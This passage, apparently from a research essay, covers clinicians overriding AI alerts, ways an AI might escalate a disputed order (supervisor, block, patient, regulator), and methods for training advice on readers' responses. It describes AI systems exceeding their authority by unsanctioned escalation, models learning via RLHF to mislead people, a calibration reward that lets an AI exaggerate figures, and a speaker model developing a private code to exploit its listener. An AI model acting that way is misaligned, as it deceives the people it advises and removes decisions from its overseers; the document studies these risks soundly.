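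It is unclear whether the clinician saw the red alerts. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements. In their discussion, Korom and colleagues write that clinicians with the tool ignored critical alerts in some cases. For this death, their account supports only the weaker claim that the clinician did not act on the alerts.

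If the alerts never appeared, a second warning sent by a route that worked might have saved the child. Repeating the alerts would probably have changed nothing if the clinician had already read and rejected them. But because so much was at stake, even a small chance that the first warning had gone unread would have justified a second. A system can't estimate that chance without a record of acknowledgements.

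### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a larger trial of AI Consult's effect on patients' health began at Penda's 16 clinics. As *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Clinicians could accept, change or ignore the advice, and the researchers added no incentives to use it.

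The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

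The raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted ones favour the AI, probably because the two groups' patients came from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

The trial rules out a large benefit more convincingly than a small one. Its sample size was chosen to detect a fall in failures from 2 to 1 percent. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Some clinicians in the control group had presumably used AI Consult before. If they had learned from its alerts, the difference between the groups would be smaller than the tool's full effect.

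The AI did improve what clinicians wrote down. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. Two explanations seem plausible for why better plans left patients' health unchanged. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians' uneven use of the advice may have weakened its effect. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's statement on the trial that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. For these patients, *L* in the rule is close to zero, so even a correct warning can avert almost no harm.

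### What the reviewed alerts show about misreading

The same panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 91.8 percent of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 percent as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5 percent of the alerts fully and 57.3 percent partly, and did not follow the rest. The panel judged 71.6 percent of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts to be unjustified.

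These figures might suggest that clinicians misread good advice about seven times in ten. The detailed counts that Agweyu and colleagues give make this harder to believe:

| What the clinician did | Number of alerts | Decisions the panel found justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel treated nearly every departure from the advice as a mistake, including most of the partial ones. In 487 of the 716 decisions it rejected, clinicians had followed some of the advice. But the panel had rated 424 of the alerts as only mostly safe and appropriate, and following part of such an alert may be the right response. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, physicians who received a poor recommendation often did well to choose a similar plan instead.

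The panel also saw only the record, so it couldn't know that the clinic had run out of a test, or that the patient had said she couldn't afford the medicine, unless the clinician had written it down. The Penda clinicians who complained about the first version gave similar reasons. In the Nigerian trial, reviewers who read only the notes rated the AI's advice more highly than the treating physicians did. The Kenyan panel also rated the advice itself, and once a reviewer has called advice appropriate, she may find it hard to see why anyone would depart from it.

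Even when a decision was unjustified, the clinician may have understood the alert. If she closed it unread or assumed that the AI was exaggerating, she misread it. But she may instead have run out of time, agreed with the alert only after the patient had left, or acted on it without recording what she did. The record can look the same in all of these cases.

The 71.6 percent also leaves out some misreadings. In 15 cases, clinicians fully followed an alert and the panel thought they were wrong to. The panel counted these cases, which may be examples of automation bias. But some of the 180 decisions it approved may also have come from clinicians who followed the alert without thinking and happened to receive good advice.

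Still, private information is unlikely to explain most of the departures. Even if it justified half of those that the panel rejected, clinicians would have made the wrong decision about more than a third of the alerts. The coaching in the earlier study also suggests this, because it halved the left-in-red rate without giving clinicians any new facts about their patients. Those with good private reasons to leave an alert in red should have kept doing so. Some clinicians may have complied only because Penda was ranking them, but independent physicians also found fewer errors in the clinicians' work. Clinicians would therefore probably have acted on many of the alerts they had left in red if they had seen them in time and known how seriously to take them.

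## Taking a concern to someone else

Escalation means bringing a concern to someone other than the expert who received it first. An AI might consider it when a physician has signed a dangerous order and another message to her is unlikely to help. The options differ in how much they take from her:

| Step | In the anticoagulant case | What it takes from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a stated reason | The physician types why she wants the full dose | A little time |
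| Request a second reader | Another physician looks at the order | Sole control of the judgement |
| Notify someone through an agreed channel | The pharmacist or her supervisor receives the concern | Some privacy and standing |
| Block the action | The order waits until someone releases it | The decision, at least for a while |
| Tell the affected person | The patient learns that the AI disagrees | Some of the patient's trust |
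| Report to an outside body | A regulator or licensing board receives a complaint | Possibly her reputation or licence |

Asking the expert for a reason isn't strictly escalation, since nobody else hears the concern, but the answer often determines whether any of the other steps makes sense. The order of the steps is approximate because many physicians would mind a message to their supervisor more than a block they could lift themselves.

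### Speaking up in cockpits and hospitals

In January 2009, a cargo plane was approaching Lubbock, Texas, in icing conditions when its flaps failed to extend properly. The first officer, who was flying, asked the captain whether she should go around (abandon the landing and climb away). He dismissed the idea and later took the controls. She didn't raise it again, and the plane crashed short of the runway, seriously injuring him. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that she told investigators the question was her way of asking to go around "without stepping on toes". She had also assumed that he had a good reason for continuing. That assumption was wrong, and an AI makes the same one when it defers to an expert's private information.

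Such silence is common in accidents. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board counted 302 crew errors in 37 airline accidents, 70 of them failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. Of 51 bad tactical decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach, 28 went unchallenged. We can't tell from these figures how often a challenge works, because a flight on which one succeeded would usually not be among the accidents.

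Graded assertiveness is a method of speaking up mildly at first and then more firmly. One version has four steps, called probe, alert, challenge and emergency. gCaptain, a maritime news site, gives an example of a probe. A ship's pilot ordered the rudder to starboard where the channel turned to port, and the third officer asked him why. The pilot looked, corrected the order and thanked the officer. Hospitals teach a similar sequence called CUS, in which the speaker says she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, then that this is a safety issue.

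*Tool*, a training page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the two-challenge rule. A team member whose concern is ignored should voice it at least twice, then go to the supervisor and further up the chain if necessary. The agency advises keeping the rule for situations with a high risk of harm, and says the person challenged must acknowledge the concern. The original rule was stricter. Guttman explains in *Video Transcript* that it comes from army aviation, where a crew member who gets no response to two challenges may take over the other's critical duties.

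An AI could follow the milder version quite closely. It would ask the physician about the full dose, state the danger plainly if she didn't answer, and then contact the pharmacist. It should tell her so, as the agency expects of human challengers. The version in which the challenger takes the controls is a worse model, because a co-pilot sees nearly everything the captain sees, whereas the AI has only the record.

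### How well these practices work

Without special preparation, teams often fail to stop a senior person's error. In *Errors During Resuscitation*, Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) had 48 hospital teams treat a simulated infant with a dangerous heart rhythm. An actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong dose of a drug, to be given in the wrong way. Half of the teams followed the order. Teams that challenged it well were less likely to follow it.

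Training can change how people behave in such exercises. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, pooled 20 studies of acute-care team training modelled on airline crew training. The training had a large effect on behaviour (1.25 standard deviations), but there was too little evidence to show that patients did better or that the effect lasted. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), an earlier review of 28 accounts from aviation, medicine and other industries, also could not establish an effect on safety.

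Training people to speak up has had mixed results. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that anaesthesia residents who had learned how to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than residents with general teamwork training. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) reviewed 11 studies and found that nurses' behaviour improved after training, but their attitudes and confidence did not. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) describes two similar programmes for anaesthetists, one of which improved speaking up while the other had no significant effect. It also found few objective measures among the 14 programmes it reviewed.

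A trial with Canadian respiratory therapy students suggests why training may fail. *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* reports that adding a computer simulation to the normal teaching of randomly chosen students made no significant difference. In the first live exercise, 18 of 23 students with the extra training and 19 of 27 without it challenged an anaesthetist firmly three times. The school mattered more, since 19 of 20 students at one succeeded in this exercise, compared with 18 of 30 at the other. The researchers tentatively credit an instructor at the first school who had encouraged students to speak up throughout their course. In another exercise months later, only 3 of 34 students used any of the CUS wording, and some looked straight at a physician's breach of sterility but afterwards insisted they hadn't noticed it.

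Much of this research concerns obstacles that an AI doesn't face in the same form, since it has no career to protect and can check every order. The studies mostly measured whether the junior person spoke up, but an AI that speaks up every time can still fail if nobody responds. The part of the two-challenge rule that applies to an AI is probably the prior agreement that a second unanswered challenge goes to a named person, who must then act on it.

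### A block on a dangerous drug combination

Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger measure in a study published in 2010. Patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the researchers changed the ordering software at their hospitals to impose a "nearly hard stop", which blocked an order for the combination unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

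In the trial, a response counted as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2 percent) and 20 of 148 without it (13.5 percent). At the rate without the block, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired response, so the block stopped roughly 85 more orders.

The block also delayed treatment that four patients needed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block was so obviously effective that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

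For roughly every 21 extra orders the block stopped, one patient faced a harmful delay. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many bleeds the stopped orders would have caused, but the trial measured only prescribing. It would also count a clinician giving up on a drug her patient urgently needed as a success, yet might not count a pharmacist who phoned after half an hour and got a dangerous order cancelled. The block's advantage over the pharmacist may therefore be smaller than it appears.

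Prescribing both drugs is sometimes right. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received the combination at its hospitals, where an order for both now prompted a call from a pharmacist. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin*, a Swedish study, found that prescribers there also seldom avoided the combination, and it suggests that some may know the risk and choose to monitor the patient's clotting closely. A pharmacist can ask whether the physician has such a plan, whereas a block stops physicians who have one as well as those who have overlooked the danger.

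### Building review into the process

An institution can decide in advance which cases get a second look, so escalation doesn't have to wait for a disagreement. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) analyses a system in which the advice itself prompts the review. An algorithm sends advice based on a calibrated score to a human, who makes the final decision and can pay to open a review first. The human and the algorithm's provider share the losses from mistakes.

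Because opening a review has a fixed cost, the human opens one only when her doubt is large enough. Yang shows that the provider does best by designing advice around the beliefs at which she starts or stops reviewing. The provider may therefore give the same advice in cases that she would have decided in opposite ways.

A hypothetical example shows how this can do damage. A wrong dose causes a loss of 200 units, which the physician and the developer share equally. A review causes the physician a loss of 15 units and always finds the right answer. In half of cases, the AI estimates a 5 percent chance that the full dose is wrong, and in the other half it estimates 95 percent. If she sees these estimates, she skips the review and chooses the dose more likely to be right. She is wrong 5 times in 100, so the total loss averages 10 units per case. If the AI labels every case "uncertain", she puts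 the chance at 50 percent and opens a review every time. The developer's expected loss falls from 5 units to zero, but the total loss rises from 10 to 15.

The physician is fully rational in this example, yet she and the AI together do worse than the AI would alone. Yang proves that this can happen and that giving the decision maker more of the liability reduces the distortion. In the example, a developer with no liability would gain nothing by hiding the figures. This supports the legal protections for developers described earlier, but only for the design of advice from a finished system. A developer with no liability also has less reason to build a more accurate system. A hospital could avoid the problem more directly by requiring the exact score and setting the threshold for review itself.

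*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing AI advice with a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a human expert and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. The first expert can't misread the AI's advice because she never receives any.

If the three judgements are independent, each human is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, the tree's accuracy is:

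*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The first term covers cases where the first human and the AI are both right. The second and third cover cases where only one of them is right and the tie-breaker sides with that one. If the humans are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the tree is right 82.6 percent of the time.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They paired people's unaided answers in every possible way and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

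The gain came from how each method settled disagreements. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 in which the AI was right and the human wrong, and 13 in which the human was right and the AI wrong. People who received advice adopted it in 34 percent of the disputes where the AI was right and resisted it in 80 percent of those where it was wrong, so they ended up right in about 17 of the 34 disputes. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disputes where it was right but overruled it in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong, so they were right in about 21. The tree therefore did better overall but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, and it would lose its advantage if the AI were wrong often enough.

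The tree still did better than AI advice in 11 of 16 comparisons when the AI explained its answer. It did worse in three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where people did little better than chance. The tree can also do worse than AI advice when the tie-breaker is weak. First readers of middling ability gained 9.7 points over AI advice when a high performer broke the ties, but lost 3.3 points when a low performer did. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for breaking ties.

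The second opinion is also the main source of extra work, since it was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases. The tree would save work for a hospital that already has two people judge every case. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), found that the tree needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements than a majority vote among humans and was up to 10 points more accurate.

Nobody in these datasets worked as a tie-breaker. A real one would know that the case was disputed, and might guess which answer came from the AI. Private information is a bigger problem for medicine. In most of these tasks everyone judged the same image, text or video, but a second physician who reads only the record knows no more about the unrecorded clot than the AI does. She will tend to side with the AI, and together they will outvote the first physician, who knows about the clot. A tie-breaker for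 treatment decisions should at least hear the first physician's reasons, even though this gives up some of the independence the tree depends on.

### When escalation is worth it

The case for escalating depends on how severe the harm would be, whether it could be undone, how confident the AI is, and how likely it is that the expert overrode it because of information the AI lacks. Severity alone is a poor guide. An overdose of a daily tablet can be dangerous, but if the team reviews the drug every morning, waiting overnight risks only the harm from one dose. An injection that dissolves clots can't be taken back, so a concern about it has to reach someone before the nurse gives it.

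The AI has to consider its own confidence together with the chance that the expert knows something it doesn't. Suppose the AI is 90 percent sure that the reduced dose is better for a patient with this record, provided there is no unrecorded reason for the full dose. If a third of the physicians who override such warnings have a good unrecorded reason, only about 60 percent of the overrides are mistakes (0.9 × ⅔).

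Now suppose that the wrong dose, whether too high or too low, causes five extra serious events per hundred patients. A pharmacist who phones the physician corrects half of the mistaken orders and wrongly talks her out of 5 percent of the justified ones. A block that nobody can lift reverses all of them. The net number of serious events that each measure prevents per hundred overrides is then:

| Overrides that are mistakes | Pharmacist's call | Absolute block |
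|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 60 of 100 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 80 of 100 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

When 60 percent of the overrides are mistakes, the call prevents more harm than the block, although it corrects only half as many mistakes. The block prevents more harm when the share is above about 66 percent. But the AI has to estimate this share itself, and an error in the estimate matters more for blocking. If it believes that 80 percent are mistakes when only 60 percent are, it will choose the block and prevent one serious event per hundred overrides, instead of the 1.4 the call would have prevented. The call is safer because the pharmacist can find out what the AI has got wrong.

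The pharmacist's time is limited too. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which studies when an automated classifier should send a case to a human, accounts for both the effort of a review and the reviewer's own mistakes. If there is time for only ten reviews, it is best to send the ten cases with the largest expected net benefit, leaving out any where it is negative. Each additional review then helps no more than the one before. An AI that escalates every disagreement soon reaches cases where calling the pharmacist does more harm than good, and the pharmacist starts to pay less attention, as physicians do after repeated alerts.

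### What escalation can damage

An expert who knows that someone will review her decisions may decide differently from the start. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) studies professional tennis, where technology can overturn an official's call, and argues that accurate review can shift the threshold for the first decision and replace one type of error with another. If the pharmacist phones only about high doses of anticoagulant, a busy physician may prescribe low doses to avoid the call. Her patients would then have fewer bleeds and more clots, and the hospital's lower count of overrides would look like an improvement.

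*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models an expert who bears a cost whenever she departs from a recommendation, such as a doctor who fears the consequences of not testing a patient the algorithm rates as high-risk. This cost makes her too responsive to the advice. One suggested remedy is to withhold the recommendation when the algorithm is least certain. An adviser that takes its concern to someone else raises the expert's cost of departing from its recommendation. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, worry that unresolved conflicts with diagnostic software could shift the burden of proof onto the physician.

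The expert may also become less candid. If her stated reason for overriding the AI goes to her supervisor, she will tend to write something safe and uninformative, and the AI will lose the best evidence it could get about whether she is right. Sending routine concerns to a pharmacist, who is a colleague and not her boss, would probably do less damage. So would keeping override counts out of her performance review.

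Confidentiality is less of an obstacle inside the treating team, since the pharmacist can normally see the record. But a patient may have told the physician something in confidence that explains the order, such as a history of drug use or a pregnancy hidden from the family. A compulsory box for reasons would put this information in a record that many people read. The physician needs a way to say that she has a reason she can't write down, and to give it to the pharmacist by phone.

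The remaining objection is that the AI may lack the authority to take a concern to someone else. A first officer who invokes the two-challenge rule follows a procedure that the captain also learned. An AI that emailed the head of department on its own initiative would have no such backing, even if its concern were sound, and staff would wonder what else it might do. The hospital should therefore decide which concerns the AI may pass on, to whom and how fast, and tell the physicians before they start using it. If the hospital has set up no such channel, the AI can still state its concern clearly to the physician and leave it in the record.

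### Telling the patient or an outside body

The patient has the strongest claim to know about a disputed dose, because he will bear the result. The AHRQ says patients and families may use the two-challenge rule, but a patient can't challenge a risk he hasn't heard of. He may also be the only person who can settle the dispute, for example by mentioning the unrecorded clot.

Messaging the patient behind the physician's back is still a bad way for the AI to inform him. He can't easily judge which of them is right, and if the message frightens him into stopping the drug altogether, his risk of a clot may be worse than the risk the AI wanted to avoid. He may also stop telling the physician things she needs to know. The case for warning a patient directly is much stronger when no clinician is actually weighing the risk for him, as with the vaccine in *Reyes*. When a clinician is weighing it, the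 hospital can routinely give every patient on anticoagulants a plain statement of the risks of each dose, which informs him without involving the AI in a dispute.

An outside body is usually too slow to stop a dose due this evening. It is better suited to repeated failures, such as a clinic ignoring hundreds of sound warnings, and best suited to cases where the institution is at fault and no internal channel can be trusted. But an AI is poorly placed to verify such accusations from records alone, and Anthropic, for one, essentially rules out unauthorised outside reporting by its models.

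Good records let humans do the reporting instead. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) recommends logging throughout an automated process so that oversight bodies and the people affected can examine individual decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, describes outside review by a tribunal, ombudsman or court. Two academics quoted there, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, want a right to human review whenever an AI assisted with a decision, even if a human made it. A patient with that right could see that the AI had warned against the dose and that the physician had given a reason. The review would come too late to prevent that patient's bleed, but it may help prevent one in a later patient.

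### Three overrides of the same warning

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* argues that types of disagreement must be distinguished before deciding how to handle them. Three physicians may sign the same full dose of anticoagulant despite the same warning, but their disagreements with the warning may be of different types.

The first cites the old lung clot that isn't in the record. The AI can't confirm this, but the claim is specific and would justify the dose, and the pharmacist can ask the patient about it, so there is nothing to escalate. The AI should offer to add the clot to the record, partly so that the night pharmacist doesn't raise the same concern. A block would do to this patient what the Philadelphia trial did to four others, and a second reader with only the old record would probably back the wrong dose.

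The second physician closes the warning in half a second and moves on to another patient, so her signature doesn't mean she considered the warning and rejected it. If the first dose is due in four hours, the AI has time to send a second message in a different form, perhaps a direct question to her phone. If she hasn't answered an hour before the dose, the AI should notify the pharmacist who has to release the drug. It should say that there is no sign she read the warning, rather than that she rejected it, because the pharmacist will handle the two situations differently.

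The third physician answers that this morning's kidney test was normal. The record shows that the normal result belongs to another patient with the same surname, and that this patient's result was worse than the previous one. Her answer is therefore evidence that she made a mistake. The AI should tell her at once which result belongs to whom, and most physicians would presumably correct the order. If she doesn't respond, it should call the pharmacist immediately, since anyone with access to the record can check this in a minute.

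A short hold is easiest to defend in this third case, if the hospital has authorised it and a human can lift it quickly. She could still have another reason she didn't mention, and a patient who gets no anticoagulant may develop a clot. The hospital could reduce that risk by letting the pharmacist, with a prescriber's approval, release the reduced dose on time while someone contacts her about the rest.

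## Training and evaluating advice by its effect on the reader

An AI that rewords, repeats or escalates its advice has to predict how the expert will respond. Developers can train the AI on experts' responses instead of writing a rule for each situation. They then reward a message for what the expert believes or decides after reading it, as well as for being correct.

In the anticoagulant case, advice can meet one of these targets and miss another. Suppose the AI correctly recommends the reduced dose, but the physician closes the message unread and makes the wrong decision. Another physician reads the message, weighs it against the unrecorded lung clot and keeps the full dose. The AI's figures helped her make the right decision, even though she rejected its recommendation. A developer who rewarded the AI whenever physicians followed its advice would penalise it in the second case.

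### A listener that accepts or rejects answers

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), an early method, trains the adviser in a game between two language models. A speaker model answers trivia questions, and a listener model, standing in for the reader, accepts or rejects each answer.

The speaker wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 questions. Software then deleted the answer itself from each response, so the listener had to judge mainly by how sure the speaker sounded. The listener gave a probability of accepting, and the researchers counted anything above the median of 0.66 as acceptance. They also checked every answer against the known solution and ranked the four possible results:

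| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Best | Second |
| Answer is wrong | Worst | Best |

These ranks yielded about 14,000 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response to the same question. The speaker was then trained to make the better response more likely. A wrong answer that the listener believes ranks lowest, so the training does not reward the speaker for sounding confident about everything.

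After training, the listener could tell the speaker's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.74, up from 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Training the same speaker only to be right raised the AUC to 0.58. The speaker also declined to answer 25 percent of questions, up from 1 percent, although every training example contained an answer.

The researchers then showed people answers to 100 questions from the original speaker and from the trained one, and left out questions whose answers the people already knew. The published counts imply that people accepted 32 of the original speaker's 42 wrong answers and 17 of the trained speaker's 41. Each speaker also gave 37 right answers, of which people accepted 31 from the original speaker and 30 from the trained one. The trained speaker was right about as often as the original, but people correctly accepted or rejected 69 percent of its answers,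 compared with 52 percent of the original's.

Only five people took part, and different people judged the two speakers' answers, so some of the difference may come from the judges. The trained speaker's manner could also be a problem. It answered an easy question about Pearl Harbor correctly and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that people may not want such a teammate.

More importantly, a physician, unlike these readers, usually knows something about the question. Rejecting a right answer is always a mistake in the trivia game, but a physician may be right to reject a recommendation that fits the record perfectly. A listener model for her would therefore need private information, and the reward would have to depend on her final order.

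### Rewarding the reader's forecast

Accepting or rejecting is a crude response to an estimate such as a 12 percent risk of bleeding. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead call a model linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if her forecasts are calibrated after she reads its text.

Their training has two stages. In the first, the model writes many paragraphs on the same question, and another model merges them into one paragraph that expresses more confidence in claims that appear more often. The original model learns to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, a reader model turns each new paragraph into probabilities for the possible answers, and the reward is:

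reward = log(probability that the reader gives to the true answer)

This is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose the evidence supports a 60 percent chance of infection. Using natural logarithms, the average reward is −0.67 if the text leads the reader to 60 percent and −0.69 if it leaves her at 50 percent. If it leads her to 90 percent, the average is −0.98, because the reward is very low in the 40 percent of cases without an infection.

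Band and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B. People who read its text made better calibrated forecasts than people who read text from a version trained for factual accuracy, and the two groups were about equally accurate. With simulated readers, the benefit extended to biomedical questions that weren't part of the training.

The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text. That instruction matters because the same reward could teach an AI to exaggerate to a sceptical reader. For example, the physician described earlier gives advice half its proper weight, so an honest 90 percent leaves her at 75 percent and earns the AI an average reward of −0.40. If the AI reports 98.8 percent instead, she ends at 90 percent and the average reward rises to −0.33. The scoring rule measures only the accuracy of her belief, so the AI loses nothing for making an inaccurate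 statement.

A developer could also score the stated figure as if the reader took it literally. But if the two scores count equally, the AI would still score highest by reporting about 95 percent. It would be safer to fix the figure at its calibrated value and let training change only the rest of the message, such as whether it mentions the date of the kidney test. The pharmacist would then see the same accurate figure as the physician.

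### Learning when to show advice

An AI can also learn whether to show its advice at all. Coarsening changes how much of a score the expert sees, whereas selective disclosure determines whether she sees it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of showing information in a given case as:

value = (chance of a wrong decision without it) − (chance of a wrong decision with it)

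There is a proof that if a system may show advice in only a limited share of cases, it should choose those where showing it has the highest value and leave out any where the value is negative. A difficult case isn't necessarily a good choice. If physicians get 45 percent of some difficult cases wrong without advice and 48 percent with it, showing the advice does harm. Advice is more useful in an easier group where it cuts errors from 30 to 20 percent.

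Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without advice. The researchers therefore used records in which some people had judged each case with advice and others without it, and trained a model to predict the error rate under each condition. This gives the value of advice for an average reader, not for the particular physician on duty. It also requires a known right answer for every training case.

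In a simulation based on earlier decisions about suspicious emails, people were right about 79 percent of the time without advice and 76 percent when they always saw it. A policy that learned when to show advice reached about 81 percent when it could show it for at most 30 percent of emails. On noisy photographs, advice usually helped, so the best selective policy was only slightly more accurate than always showing it, at about 86 percent versus 85.

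Giacchetta and colleagues then tested the policy on 545 people, each of whom classified 20 emails or 20 photographs. Some could request advice on up to 6 or 14 items, while for others the policy chose when to show it. On photographs, people were right 80 percent of the time when the policy chose and 77 percent when they chose. On emails, the figures were 82 and 83 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. No group always saw the advice, so the study can't establish that showing it selectively was better than always showing it.

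People followed 85 percent of the email advice they hadn't asked for and 96 percent of the advice they requested. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people value information more when they choose it. But people presumably ask for advice when they are unsure, which would make them more likely to follow it anyway.

In a hospital, a policy like this could reduce interruptions, but it shouldn't prevent the physician from seeing an estimate she asks for. The system predicts the value of advice from the record, and she may have just learned something that makes the estimate much more useful. When she gets no message, she also needs to know whether the AI found no problem or withheld advice that the policy predicted wouldn't help.

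### Speakers that exploit their listener

Training with a listener model saves people from having to read the messages. Its main weakness is that the speaker may learn to influence that model in ways that don't work on people or other models.

Wang, White and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, using a game in which a speaker sees three images of coloured shapes and describes one for a listener to pick out. When the speaker could use only 15 word units, all suited to shapes and colours, the listener it had trained with picked the right image in 90 percent of new games, and a new listener did so in 80 percent.

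The researchers then gave the speaker a vocabulary of about 51,000 units. It still succeeded in 94 percent of new games with its training listener, but in only 36 percent with other listeners, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Just 1 percent of the units it used came from the vocabulary of shapes and colours. The rest were new to the listener, yet it interpreted them with high confidence, so the speaker had learned a private, nonsensical code.

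The remedy was to train the speaker with an ensemble, a group of listeners trained on different data. They all match "red circle" to the right image. But if they confidently match a nonsense phrase to different images, their average probability for the right one is close to a third, and the speaker gains nothing by using the phrase. With 30 listeners, the share of relevant units rose from 1 to 48 percent, and the gap between familiar and new listeners closed. Randomly switching off parts of a single listener to create variety didn't help, because the listener stayed overconfident.

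Training a model with a machine listener can help people understand its descriptions, but it can also make them longer. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026), a model described objects in photographs for people to click on. After training that rewarded the model whenever a machine listener succeeded, people found the right object 86.0 percent of the time, up from 75.2 percent, but the average description grew from 15.4 to 18.1 words.

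Another version earned rewards as the machine listener's guesses moved closer to the object with each word. Its descriptions averaged 4.4 words and worked well with a machine listener in testing, but people's success rate fell slightly, to 73.9 percent. When Wright and Suhr replaced the training listener with one that imitated human eye movements, people succeeded 75.5 percent of the time, with descriptions averaging 4.0 words. A different reward based on the same eye movements raised success to 80.0 percent, but the descriptions averaged 9.5 words. Training with a more humanlike listener helped, but the results also depended heavily on what the researchers rewarded. People's own descriptions still did best, with a success rate of 92.5 percent and an average of 3.4 words.

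An adviser's equivalent of the private code might be a phrase that makes every simulated physician cut the dose but means little to a real one. An ensemble could prevent that if the simulated physicians react differently to the phrase, but it can't protect against a weakness they all share. For example, if they all trust a citation that mentions the right drug without supporting the recommendation, the AI will learn to supply such citations. Real physicians seem to have this weakness too, as Chanda and colleagues found, so testing the AI's persuasiveness on real readers wouldn't expose the problem either.

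### Approval and true outcomes

An adviser can also learn to persuade if its reward depends on whether people approve of its answers. Take the informative hedger described earlier, which is right in 80 of 100 cases and hedges 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A reader who rejects the hedged answers and accepts the rest makes 84 correct decisions. If the adviser stated every answer plainly and she accepted them all, she would make only 80. But she would accept 100 answers instead of 80, so a reward for acceptance would train the adviser to stop hedging, whereas a reward for correct decisions would preserve the hedges.

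Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, rewards responses that people are likely to rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that RLHF made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers, by 24.1 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18.3 points for computer programs. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced much of this evidence to major bugs in the experiments. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. The reported increases are therefore poor evidence of how strong the effect is, though Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

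Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *RLHS*. They trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop who couldn't see the products' features. A language model played the customers and rated the advice. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had decided whether to buy and found out whether the product met its needs.

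Two hundred people then used the chatbots. The researchers scored each decision −1 if the person bought something without the feature they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, with 1 for buying at the lowest available price.

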